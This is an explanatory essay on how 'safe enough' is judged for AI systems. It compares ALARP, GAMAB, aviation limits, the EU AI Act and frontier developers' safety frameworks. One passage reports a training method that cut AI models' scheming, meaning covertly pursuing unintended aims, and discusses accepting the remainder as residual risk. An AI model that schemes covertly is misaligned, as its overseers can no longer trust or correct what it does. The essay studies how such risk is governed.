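# Choosing the reference point for when an AI system is safe enough

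## What "safe enough" is measured against

In safety engineering, a system is safe enough when its risk passes a test that someone has set, and the test rarely requires zero risk. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, start from the conflict between wanting to remove every risk that can physically be removed and having limited resources to do it. A risk acceptance criterion is the stated rule for where to stop. Every such rule compares the system's risk with something else, which is the reference point. A regulator could reach opposite verdicts on the same driverless car depending on whether it compares the car's risk with the cost of making the car safer or with the record of human drivers.

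Aviation, nuclear power and the railways settled on their reference points over decades. Most developers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, most of them not fixed in advance) have not stated one. The main candidates and the vocabulary come from those older industries.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of potential harm, and harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers it to the definition in ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an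 organisation's objectives, good or bad, which includes losing a contract as well as loss of life.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, but very different risks can have the same product. At one imaginary plant, an accident with a yearly chance of one in a thousand would kill all ten workers. At another, an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million would kill all 10,000 people in the neighbouring town. Both plants have 0.01 expected deaths a year.

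The two plants differ on the two measures that regulators mostly use. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a system kills or harms one particular person. It is one in a thousand for a worker at the first plant and one in a million for a resident of the town, so the first plant is a thousand times worse on this measure. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people at once, and on this measure the second plant is more worrying. Haugen and Rausand note that what people accept depends partly on the feeling that one catastrophe is worse than many small accidents. Some regulators set a separate limit to reflect this feeling, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

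Inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds safety measures, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Acceptance criteria normally apply to the residual risk. Tolerating a risk also differs slightly from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further if they can. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

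The Norwegian standard for risk assessment, NS 5814, requires analysts to set their criteria before doing the analysis. This is sensible because anyone who already knows the result can choose criteria that the system passes.

### The unit of exposure

A probability such as "one in a million" describes a risk only when it has a unit, such as per year, per hour, per mile or per task. The choice of unit can change whether a system is judged safe enough.

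Suppose a human clerk handles 10 insurance claims an hour and makes a harmful mistake in one claim out of 1,000. An AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision) handles 1,000 claims an hour and makes a harmful mistake in one out of 2,000. The agent is twice as safe as the clerk when measured per claim, but 50 times as dangerous when measured per hour, because it makes 0.5 harmful mistakes an hour and the clerk makes 0.01.

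Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the number of claims changes. If the office receives as many claims as before, the agent halves the year's mistakes, and the per-claim figure is the useful one. If fast, cheap processing leads people to file a hundred times as many claims, the year's mistakes rise fiftyfold, and a per-claim criterion would not reflect the increase.

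Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal mined in the United States fell steeply, while accidental deaths per mine employee rose slightly. Whether mining got safer depends on which measure is used. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic treats such choices as unavoidable. He argues that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that assessing risk always mixes science with judgement. Even someone who rejects the word "constructed" can accept the point about units, because accident data can't settle which denominator to use.

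Risk also adds up with scale under limits that look extremely strict. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An airliner exactly at that limit, flying 3,000 hours a year, has a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year. For a fleet of 20,000 such airliners, the yearly chance is about six in a hundred, or one failure every 17 years or so. A passenger has reason to care about the figure for one airliner, while an aviation authority has reason to care about the figure for the fleet, which is the closer comparison for a popular AI model.

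### Five kinds of reference point

The rules now in use, or on offer for AI, draw on five reference points.

- The cost of further reduction: the operator keeps lowering the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The British name is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".
- The existing system: a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces, a rule that French transport engineers call GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon*.
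- Human performance: an automated system must cause less harm overall than people doing the same task, which goes by the name of positive risk balance.
- Background mortality: a new system may add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate of any age group. This is MEM, minimum endogenous mortality, and it comes from German transport. The deaths that Haugen and Rausand count in that rate are those due to "technological facts", such as work, machines, transport and sport, and the rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15.
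- A fixed limit: an authority names a number that the risk must not exceed, as with the one in a billion above.

Haugen and Rausand see three attitudes behind these rules. The first, utility, is that money should go where it reduces the most risk for society as a whole. The second, equality, is that no member of society should bear more than a given level of risk, whatever it costs to protect that person. The third, technology, is that the state of the art is good enough, because people have already implicitly accepted its risks and should go on accepting them.

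ALARP is mostly a utility rule, and MEM and fixed limits on individual risk are equality rules. GAMAB reflects the third attitude, and the comparison with humans mostly does too, since society already lives with human drivers and doctors. That attitude depends on the factual claim that people accept the risks they live with. The modern debate about acceptable risk began as an argument over this claim.

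### Do people accept the risks they live with?

*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) makes the classic case for measuring "safe enough" against the risks society already accepts. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, reasoned that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer what risk is acceptable from accident statistics, without asking anybody.

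Starr plotted deaths per hour of exposure against a money measure of benefit for a range of activities. The risk people tolerated seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit. For the same benefit, they also seemed to tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks, much as a different background death rate does in MEM. Starr applied the method to nuclear power, then a young industry. Conventional power stations were associated with about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of capacity, and because society evidently tolerated that rate, it could serve as a criterion for reactors. This was an early use of the existing system as a reference point.

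The weak step is inferring that people accept a risk because they live with it. They may not know about the risk, or may have no way to escape it. Starr saw part of this problem and warned that authorities or dogma can distort the acceptance of involuntary risks.

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly. 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the present risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk for each of 30 activities and technologies. Present risks and benefits showed little systematic relationship, and the participants generally thought present risks were unacceptably high. The levels of risk they called acceptable, however, did rise with benefit. The participants therefore agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but not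 that the existing balance was already right.

This is weak evidence about the general public, because the participants all belonged to one civic group and gave up nothing by answering that a risk should be lower. Still, the study exposes a gap in Starr's method, which treats the status quo as proof of consent and so cannot detect when people object to it.

The same researchers later raised the more general objection that people accept options, never a level of risk on its own. A patient who takes a drug with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal reaction has accepted the drug, including its benefits, given the alternatives. If an equally good drug with a one in a million chance becomes available, the patient will refuse the old one, even though its risk has not changed.

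If that is right, there is no universal number for acceptable risk, and copying a number from one technology to another ignores the benefits and alternatives that made it acceptable. The objection is strongest against fixed limits and MEM, which take no account of benefit. Their defenders can fairly reply that many of the people a technology endangers get little out of it and never chose it, and that a limit that ignores the benefits to everyone else protects them.

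### Where AI companies draw the line

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. Twelve companies have done so. Most of these policies set capability thresholds rather than a risk level of the kind found in aviation.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers an action when a model reaches it, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is "the model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon". A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of stated severity, per stated unit of exposure. One example is "the model must not add more than one in 100,000 per year to the chance of an event that kills over 1,000 people". Both examples are invented, but real frameworks look much more like the first.

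The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the companies' documents in November 2025. Meta had three tiers. It could release a model that gave no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, could not release one that gave significant help, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such a scenario. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also defined their levels in words, by what a model might do or help someone do, and did not explain how they had arrived at them. xAI instead set numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. xAI had not tied these test rates to any particular route to harm. The institute found no public framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

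Working with capabilities is practical because a company can test what a model does before releasing it, whereas nobody has accident statistics for a catastrophe that has not happened. But capability is only one component of risk. Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out some attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The yearly chance of at least one success rises from about 1% to just under 10%. With 10 people trying, it rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. The model adds the same amount to each attempt in both cases and would cross the same capability threshold, but the risk differs roughly tenfold. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds in real frameworks mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out the threat landscape, which makes it hard to justify how strong a safeguard needs to be.

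*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the fullest check on whether companies have stated how much risk they would accept. It scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

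Most of the twelve companies describe in words outcomes they want to prevent, and eight scored 25% or more for doing so. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company gave a probability to go with the severity, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. Risk includes both, and without a probability, a company willing to accept a one in ten yearly chance of such an event could publish the same description as one that would accept no more than one in a million. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach any risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds.

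These scores measure documents rather than conduct, and a company may have stricter limits in private. SaferAI adapted the standard from nuclear power and aviation in its own earlier work, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the results don't cover its February 2026 policy. The finding that probabilities are missing is more reliable than the percentages because it doesn't depend on how anyone weights the 65 criteria.

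Capability thresholds also require choosing a reference point. Help from a model counts as "significant" only by comparison with what a person could do without it, and a model "uniquely" enables an attack only if no search engine, textbook or rival model would have been enough. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines that developers have used: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The same model could pass when compared with one of these baselines and fail when compared with another.

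## Reducing risk until more would cost too much

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the rule that uses the cost of reducing risk further as its reference point. It is central to British health and safety law, which often uses the wording "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator for work-related risks, treats the two phrases as equivalent.

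### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide which precautions were "reasonably practicable". According to its ruling, reproduced in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

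ALARP requires a safety measure unless its costs grossly exceed its benefits, so an operator may have to pay for a measure that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. The operator also has to prove that the costs are grossly disproportionate. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

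Inspectors usually compare an operator's precautions with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after talking to employers, unions, trade associations and others. They go back to weighing risk against sacrifice when good practice doesn't exist or doesn't fit, as can happen with a new technology. Even then, they often decide by common sense, without a calculation.

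### The three regions

On its own, this test would permit any risk, however high, that was expensive enough to reduce. HSE therefore applies it within a framework of three regions, which it set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The boundaries between the regions are levels of a person's yearly risk of death.

| Region | Workers | Public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
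| Tolerable | between the two limits | between the two limits | The operator reduces the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty still applies |

The framework grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE acknowledged that using the word "tolerable" about industrial risk was new. The limit for workers, one in 1,000, came from existing dangerous trades. According to the consultancy Risktec, that was roughly the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them.

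These upper limits are lenient. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,600 in mining and 1 in 21,400 in construction. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", so whether a risk is acceptable usually depends on the ALARP test. HSE also treats the figures as guidelines and will override them. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which the guidelines class as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because the danger fell on tenants whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks.

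A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If a product exposed 100 million people to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 each, it would kill about 5,000 of them a year without exceeding the public limit for anyone. HSE recognises that low individual risks can add up to a total that society won't accept.

The framework is still in force. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles.

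### One calculation

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant could install a safety system for £3 million, and the system would avert 0.04 deaths a year for 25 years, or one death in all. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output. The ratio of cost to benefit is

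£3,000,000 ÷ (0.04 × 25 × £2,264,000) ≈ 1.3.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would not install the system, because the ratio of costs to benefits is above 1. Under ALARP, the operator must install it unless that ratio exceeds the disproportion factor, the level above which costs count as grossly disproportionate to benefits.

HSE has no formula for this factor, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At any of these values, the operator has to buy the £3 million system. If the system cost £6 million, the ratio would be 2.7, and the operator could refuse to buy it for a low risk to the public but not where a factor of 3 applied to workers. At £10 million, the ratio would be 4.4, and only the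 factor of 10 would require the operator to buy it.

The choice of discount rate also affects the result. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future safety benefits at 1.5%, because it reasons that people value safety more as they grow richer. At 1.5%, the deaths averted over 25 years are worth about £1.9 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit for the £3 million system rises to 1.6. An analyst who wrongly discounted the benefits at 3.5% would get a ratio of about 2.0, which is at the limit for a low public risk.

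The estimate of 0.04 deaths a year is usually much less certain than either rate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that circulated among pipeline operators, warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, this is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure unless the operator has used the cautious end of the range.

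### The case for ALARP

An operator who meets a fixed limit can stop there, but ALARP requires the operator to keep looking for worthwhile measures, even in the broadly acceptable region. The operator may rightly find none. When a safety measure gets cheaper, it can become compulsory without any change to the rule. However, HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP forces standards up continually. A better control becomes compulsory only once its cost is no longer grossly disproportionate, and an old plant may never have to match a modern one.

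ALARP's other main merit is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. HSE defines the "dutyholder", the party legally responsible for controlling a risk, as the person or organisation that creates it. The burden matters most when evidence is thin, because a dutyholder who cannot prove gross disproportion has to reduce the risk further. According to Ministry of Defence training slides (2019), HSE does not consider the dutyholder's size or finances when it assesses the sacrifice.

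### What critics object to

The most familiar complaint is that ALARP puts a price on life. HSE replies that its figure values small reductions in many people's risk, and is not the value society or a court would put on a real person's life. Any organisation with a finite safety budget trades money against lives, whether or not it names a price. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* guidance argues that using evidence-based values more widely makes such decisions more consistent. This answers the charge of callousness well, but it is a weaker answer to a neighbour of the plant, who bears the remaining risk while the operator keeps the money saved.

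Another difficulty is that the operator estimates its own costs, and often the probability of its own accidents, and it gains if the cost estimates are high and the probability estimates are low. The UKOPA checklist is meant to limit this bias. Operators may count only costs that they bear themselves and that the measure strictly requires, and they must count every safety benefit to workers and the public. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from its directorate for hazardous installations, adds that operators must subtract from the costs any gains of their own, such as spending less to replace damaged plant. These rules work when an inspector knows enough about the plant to challenge the figures.

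Under ALARP, a company can also leave a serious danger in place because removing it is expensive. The checklist gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200, with a yearly chance of one in 100,000. Over a plant life of 25 years, and at the values of the time, preventing it was worth £8,200. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend only about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. For rare disasters, how much a company must spend depends almost entirely on a probability that is very hard to estimate. If the true chance of this explosion were one in 1,000, the company would have to spend about £8.2 million.

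### Radiation and the American retreat from ALARA

Radiation protection has a similar rule, ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". American nuclear operators have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and reduce them further where reasonable. The rule relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe, so every reduction prevents some harm.

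In May 2025, President Trump called this approach flawed in Executive Order 14300 and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright moved to remove ALARA from the Department of Energy's own rules to lower the cost of nuclear energy. The department kept its fixed dose limits.

The dispute is partly about whether very small doses cause harm. If they don't, spending money to reduce them has no benefit, and a well-run ALARA programme should already have stopped doing so. Critics believe that in practice operators keep cutting doses long after it stops being useful. If small doses do cause some cancers, dropping ALARA lets an employer leave workers exposed to any dose under the limit, even when a cheap shield would halve it.

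### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

European lawmakers argued over whether cost should count. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this requirement was unworkable.

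Their main evidence comes from medical devices. The Commission had taken the phrase from European device law but left out that law's definition, which requires reducing risk "as far as possible" without harming the balance of benefit and risk. It had also read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP, and the European version of the standard then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

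Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule without a principled stopping point encourages companies to choose one privately. They preferred the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which introduced reasonableness and weighed costs against benefits. The certifiers and consultants had an interest in a more lenient rule, so their complaints are weak evidence about whether patients were worse off. The advice to keep the cost analysis elsewhere is better evidence, because it shows that companies still weighed costs but did so where regulators were less likely to see it.

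The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, dropped "as far as possible". Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and they must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate. This compromise does not fully settle whether providers may stop reducing risk when doing more would cost too much. For example, retraining a model from scratch may be technically feasible but cost a hundred times what it is worth, and the wording does not clearly excuse a provider from doing it.

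### ALARP for a model with countable errors

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, apply the rule to a narrow AI system. They trained an image classifier to label X-rays of welds as sound, cracked, porous, or lacking penetration (where the weld metal does not go deep enough). They then compared three ways of inspecting a weld: a human checked every image, the model checked every image alone, or the model sent an image to a human when it detected a possible crack or lack of penetration, the two more dangerous defects.

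The expected cost of each approach was calculated by multiplying the probability of every possible error by its cost, including the cost of a leak or rupture. For a sound weld, human inspection cost £350, the model alone £93 and the combination £44. For a cracked weld, human inspection was cheapest at £1,350, including the repair. The model cost £3,156 and the combination £3,441, because the model sometimes passed a cracked weld as sound. If the three defects were equally common, the combination was the best choice when more than about 84.5% of welds were sound.

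The method accounts for uncertainty about the error rate. The classifier correctly identified all 60 test welds that lacked penetration, yet its expected cost for such welds was still about £1,150 higher than the human's. Sixty correct answers cannot rule out an error rate of one or two per cent, and the calculation includes the expected cost of those possible errors. A developer can lower that cost by testing more, which is a sensible way to quantify the burden of proof.

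Di Francesco and colleagues' stopping rule is not quite ALARP, because it ends testing when another test would cost more than it is worth, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. For 100 welds that lack penetration, they value further testing at £5,107 at most. A factor of 3 would raise that to about £15,300. HSE also does not let operators use cost-benefit analysis to abandon good practice unless the replacement is at least as effective. In this example the human inspector makes no mistakes, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic but chose as the hardest benchmark for the model. Compared with such an inspector, the combined approach saves money partly by letting some defective welds through, so HSE would have good grounds to refuse it.

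The example also depends on a short list of possible errors, each with a cost. A general-purpose model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software has no such list.

### ALARP for frontier models

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York propose applying ALARP to frontier models through safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain first formally required them in the nuclear industry in 1965. The researchers complain that AI developers mostly write safety cases about a finished model, when the cheapest chances to reduce risk may come earlier. For instance, a developer worried about biological weapons could filter dangerous material out of the training data as well as training the finished model to refuse related requests.

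This fits ALARP well because a measure that is grossly expensive just before release may have been practicable a year earlier. A developer who considers only the final weeks will find very few practicable measures.

In their one paragraph on ALARP, they observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to carry infinite severity, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. Once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, the "risk owner", here the developer, might choose to deploy anyway. But if the severity really were infinite, no cost could be disproportionate to it, so ALARP gives a stopping point only after somebody puts a finite value on the loss. They give no such value and no disproportion factor. In the British system, a regulator or court can overrule the risk owner, and some risks are unacceptable whatever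 it would cost to reduce them. Without those two restraints, the developer alone would decide how much danger to impose on other people to save its own money.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported a training method that cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this example to suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Under ALARP, a large reduction does not by itself justify accepting the remainder. The developer would have to list the next available measures, estimate how far each would lower the rate and what it would cost, and show that every measure's cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

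### When good practice is unsettled

A British chemical company can usually settle what is practicable by looking up good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. For new technologies, HSE advises following good practice where it exists, then weighing each further measure against its cost. With AI, this weighing would become the normal procedure instead of the exception, and it would depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

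The most cautious company's practice does not settle what ALARP requires. HSE warns its staff that a high standard is not necessarily ALARP just because a few employers have adopted it, since they may have had their own reasons. If one AI developer pays outside experts to spend two months attacking each new model, a rival would not necessarily have to do the same. But the rival would find it harder to argue that the measure was impossible or ruinous, and under ALARP it would have to support that argument with figures.

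HSE has not exempted AI. At a January 2026 board meeting, it noted that existing law already requires dutyholders to manage the risks AI creates in their workplaces (HSE, 2026). HSE's remit is risk from work, which clearly covers a company whose AI agent controls a forklift truck. The remit applies much less naturally to someone at home who uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

### Whether lost revenue counts

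For a frontier developer, the main cost of a safety measure is often delay. An extra round of testing may need few staff but hold back a very valuable product. The UKOPA checklist allows operators to count business losses from a shutdown needed solely to install a safety measure, but it distinguishes lost production from deferred production. If a company pauses an oil platform for repairs, the oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later. It may therefore count roughly the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the income itself.

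Suppose a new model would earn £100 million a month, and further safety testing would delay its release by three months. If the revenue is lost, the delay costs £300 million. If the revenue is only deferred, the delay costs about £2.6 million in interest at 3.5% a year. With a disproportion factor of 10 and HSE's current value for preventing a death, the developer would have to accept the delay if testing averted at least 13 expected deaths when revenue is lost, or 0.12 when it is deferred. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, testing would have to lower its probability by 1.3 percentage points or by about one in 8,600, respectively.

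AI developers can fairly claim that a delay loses them much of the revenue. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but a model goes out of date as better ones appear, so a three-month delay can take three months off its commercial life. However, £300 million overstates the loss if customers keep paying for the company's previous model in the meantime. An operator who relies on lost production must also show that better scheduling would not change the result, and a developer could often reduce the delay by testing while preparing the launch.

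Sales lost to a competitor are harder to classify. They are a cost to the developer, and the checklist includes costs to the dutyholder. For society they are mostly a transfer, because customers still get a model and another company gets the money. The loss also depends on what competitors have to do. A developer that delays alone may lose customers for good, but if every developer has to run the same tests, each will keep most of its customers. A measure can therefore be grossly disproportionate for one company acting alone but practicable for the whole industry, which is a reason for a regulator to do the calculation.

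Developers may also argue that delay harms the public, for example by holding back a model that would help doctors. The checklist excludes costs that fall on other parties, so a company could not use this argument to avoid a safety measure. HSE does, however, consider losses to consumers, such as reduced choice, when it decides whether to propose a regulation. This division is sensible because a company that profits from an early release is a poor judge of how much a delay would harm others.

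## At least as safe as the system it replaces

ALARP depends on estimates of cost and probability, and for a new technology both may be guesswork. A regulator can avoid much of this guesswork by comparing the new system with the one it replaces. If people have lived with the old system for decades, the regulator can require the new one to be at least as safe, without pricing a life or choosing an acceptable number of deaths.

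### The French rule

The best-known version is GAMAB, the French transport rule. According to Haugen and Rausand, it requires every new guided transport system, such as a metro or tram, to offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. The Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), on the safety of guided public transport, uses a near-identical phrase, *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME. The rule protects passengers, staff and third parties, and it covers changes to existing systems as well as new ones.

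A new line exactly as dangerous as the old one would satisfy the words "at least", although Haugen and Rausand read them as requiring continuous improvement. In its guide to the rule, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), STRMTG, the French state's technical service for cableways and guided transport, describes the aim as not going backwards. Standards rise because the decree also requires the comparison to take account of advances in accepted engineering practice. A tram only as safe as one from 1985 could therefore fail.

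The rule takes no account of cost. ALARP would require an operator to add a cheap device that would save more lives, but this rule lets the operator leave it out if the new line is already safer than the old one and accepted practice doesn't include the device.

### What "overall" permits

Suppose an old metro line has 2 deaths a year from platform falls and 1 from collisions. Its driverless replacement would have 0.5 from falls and 2 from collisions. Total deaths would drop from 3 to 2.5 a year, so the new line would pass a test that compares only totals, even though collision deaths would double.

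The driverless line would fail under the French guide. STRMTG separates "collective" accidents, such as collisions, derailments and fires, from "individual" ones, such as a train striking a pedestrian. An operator may not offset a higher collective risk with lower individual risks, because collective accidents are more severe and attract more media attention. The operator would have to bring collision risk back down to the old level, no matter how many falls the driverless line had prevented.

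This restriction makes sense if societal risk matters separately from individual risk. An average of two collision deaths a year could mean one disaster every 50 years that kills 100 people. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will find the restriction perverse, since it can block a line that would save half a life a year.

STRMTG also doesn't let the operator include in the comparison any road deaths that a new tram prevents by drawing people out of their cars. Otherwise a tram that prevented five road deaths a year could kill four more passengers a year than the old tram and still count as an improvement. STRMTG expects that this would inevitably make new lines less safe. But if the restriction makes trams so expensive that a city builds fewer of them, more people will stay in their cars.

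### When the European railway rule accepts a comparison

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how railway companies must assess significant changes. It mainly concerns mainline railways. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The regulator there can exclude metros from it, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024).

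A company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate which method the company uses. A company that chooses comparison needs a "reference system" that meets four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
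- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

If the reference system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The company can then derive its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or record. If the new system differs from the reference system, the company must use another reference system or one of the other two methods to show that the new system is still at least as safe. If it cannot, it must add safety measures to deal with the differences.

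For instance, a company might want to move a signalling system from a line with a top speed of 160 km/h to one with a top speed of 250 km/h. The existing record would still be useful for hazards that don't depend on speed, such as a power cut in the control room. The company would need a separate argument about braking distances.

Two provisions keep the standard from weakening over time. The reference system must still qualify for approval, so a company cannot justify a new design by comparing it to an obsolete one. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must also count recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. Ten small changes can therefore require a full assessment even if none would do so alone.

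The French guide is stricter in some respects. STRMTG allows comparison only where no relevant engineering standards apply, and the operator must justify its claim to have found every difference between the two systems. The operator also cannot prove a whole line safe just by proving each component safe, because the components interact in ways specific to each line.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

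Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like a fixed limit, but regulators derived it from the record of earlier aircraft. British regulators began the reasoning in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, gives the steps:

1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
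2. About 10% of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million flight-hours.
3. New aircraft should do no worse, so all their system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours.
4. Nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and divided the total equally among them. Each may occur at most once per billion flight-hours.

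The first two steps use the accident record, and the third is an equivalence rule like GAMAB. The fourth is a convenience, and JAA calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, the total would be ten times the target.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. In the earlier example of a fleet of 20,000 airliners, a single condition at the limit would cause about one failure every 17 years, and a hundred such conditions would cause about six a year.

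The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the Concorde-era values. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. The FAA does not treat them as targets for the accident rate, and meeting the value for a failure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can foreseeably cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Aviation's safety record is therefore evidence for the values combined with these design rules, and another industry that copies only the values cannot rely on that record.

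JAA warns that the method does not apply directly to software, because nobody can feasibly assess the number and kinds of errors that remain after testing. Aviation authorities instead control how companies develop the software. An AI model presents the same difficulty, because nobody can list the failure conditions among which to divide a total.

### Medical devices and the problem of drift

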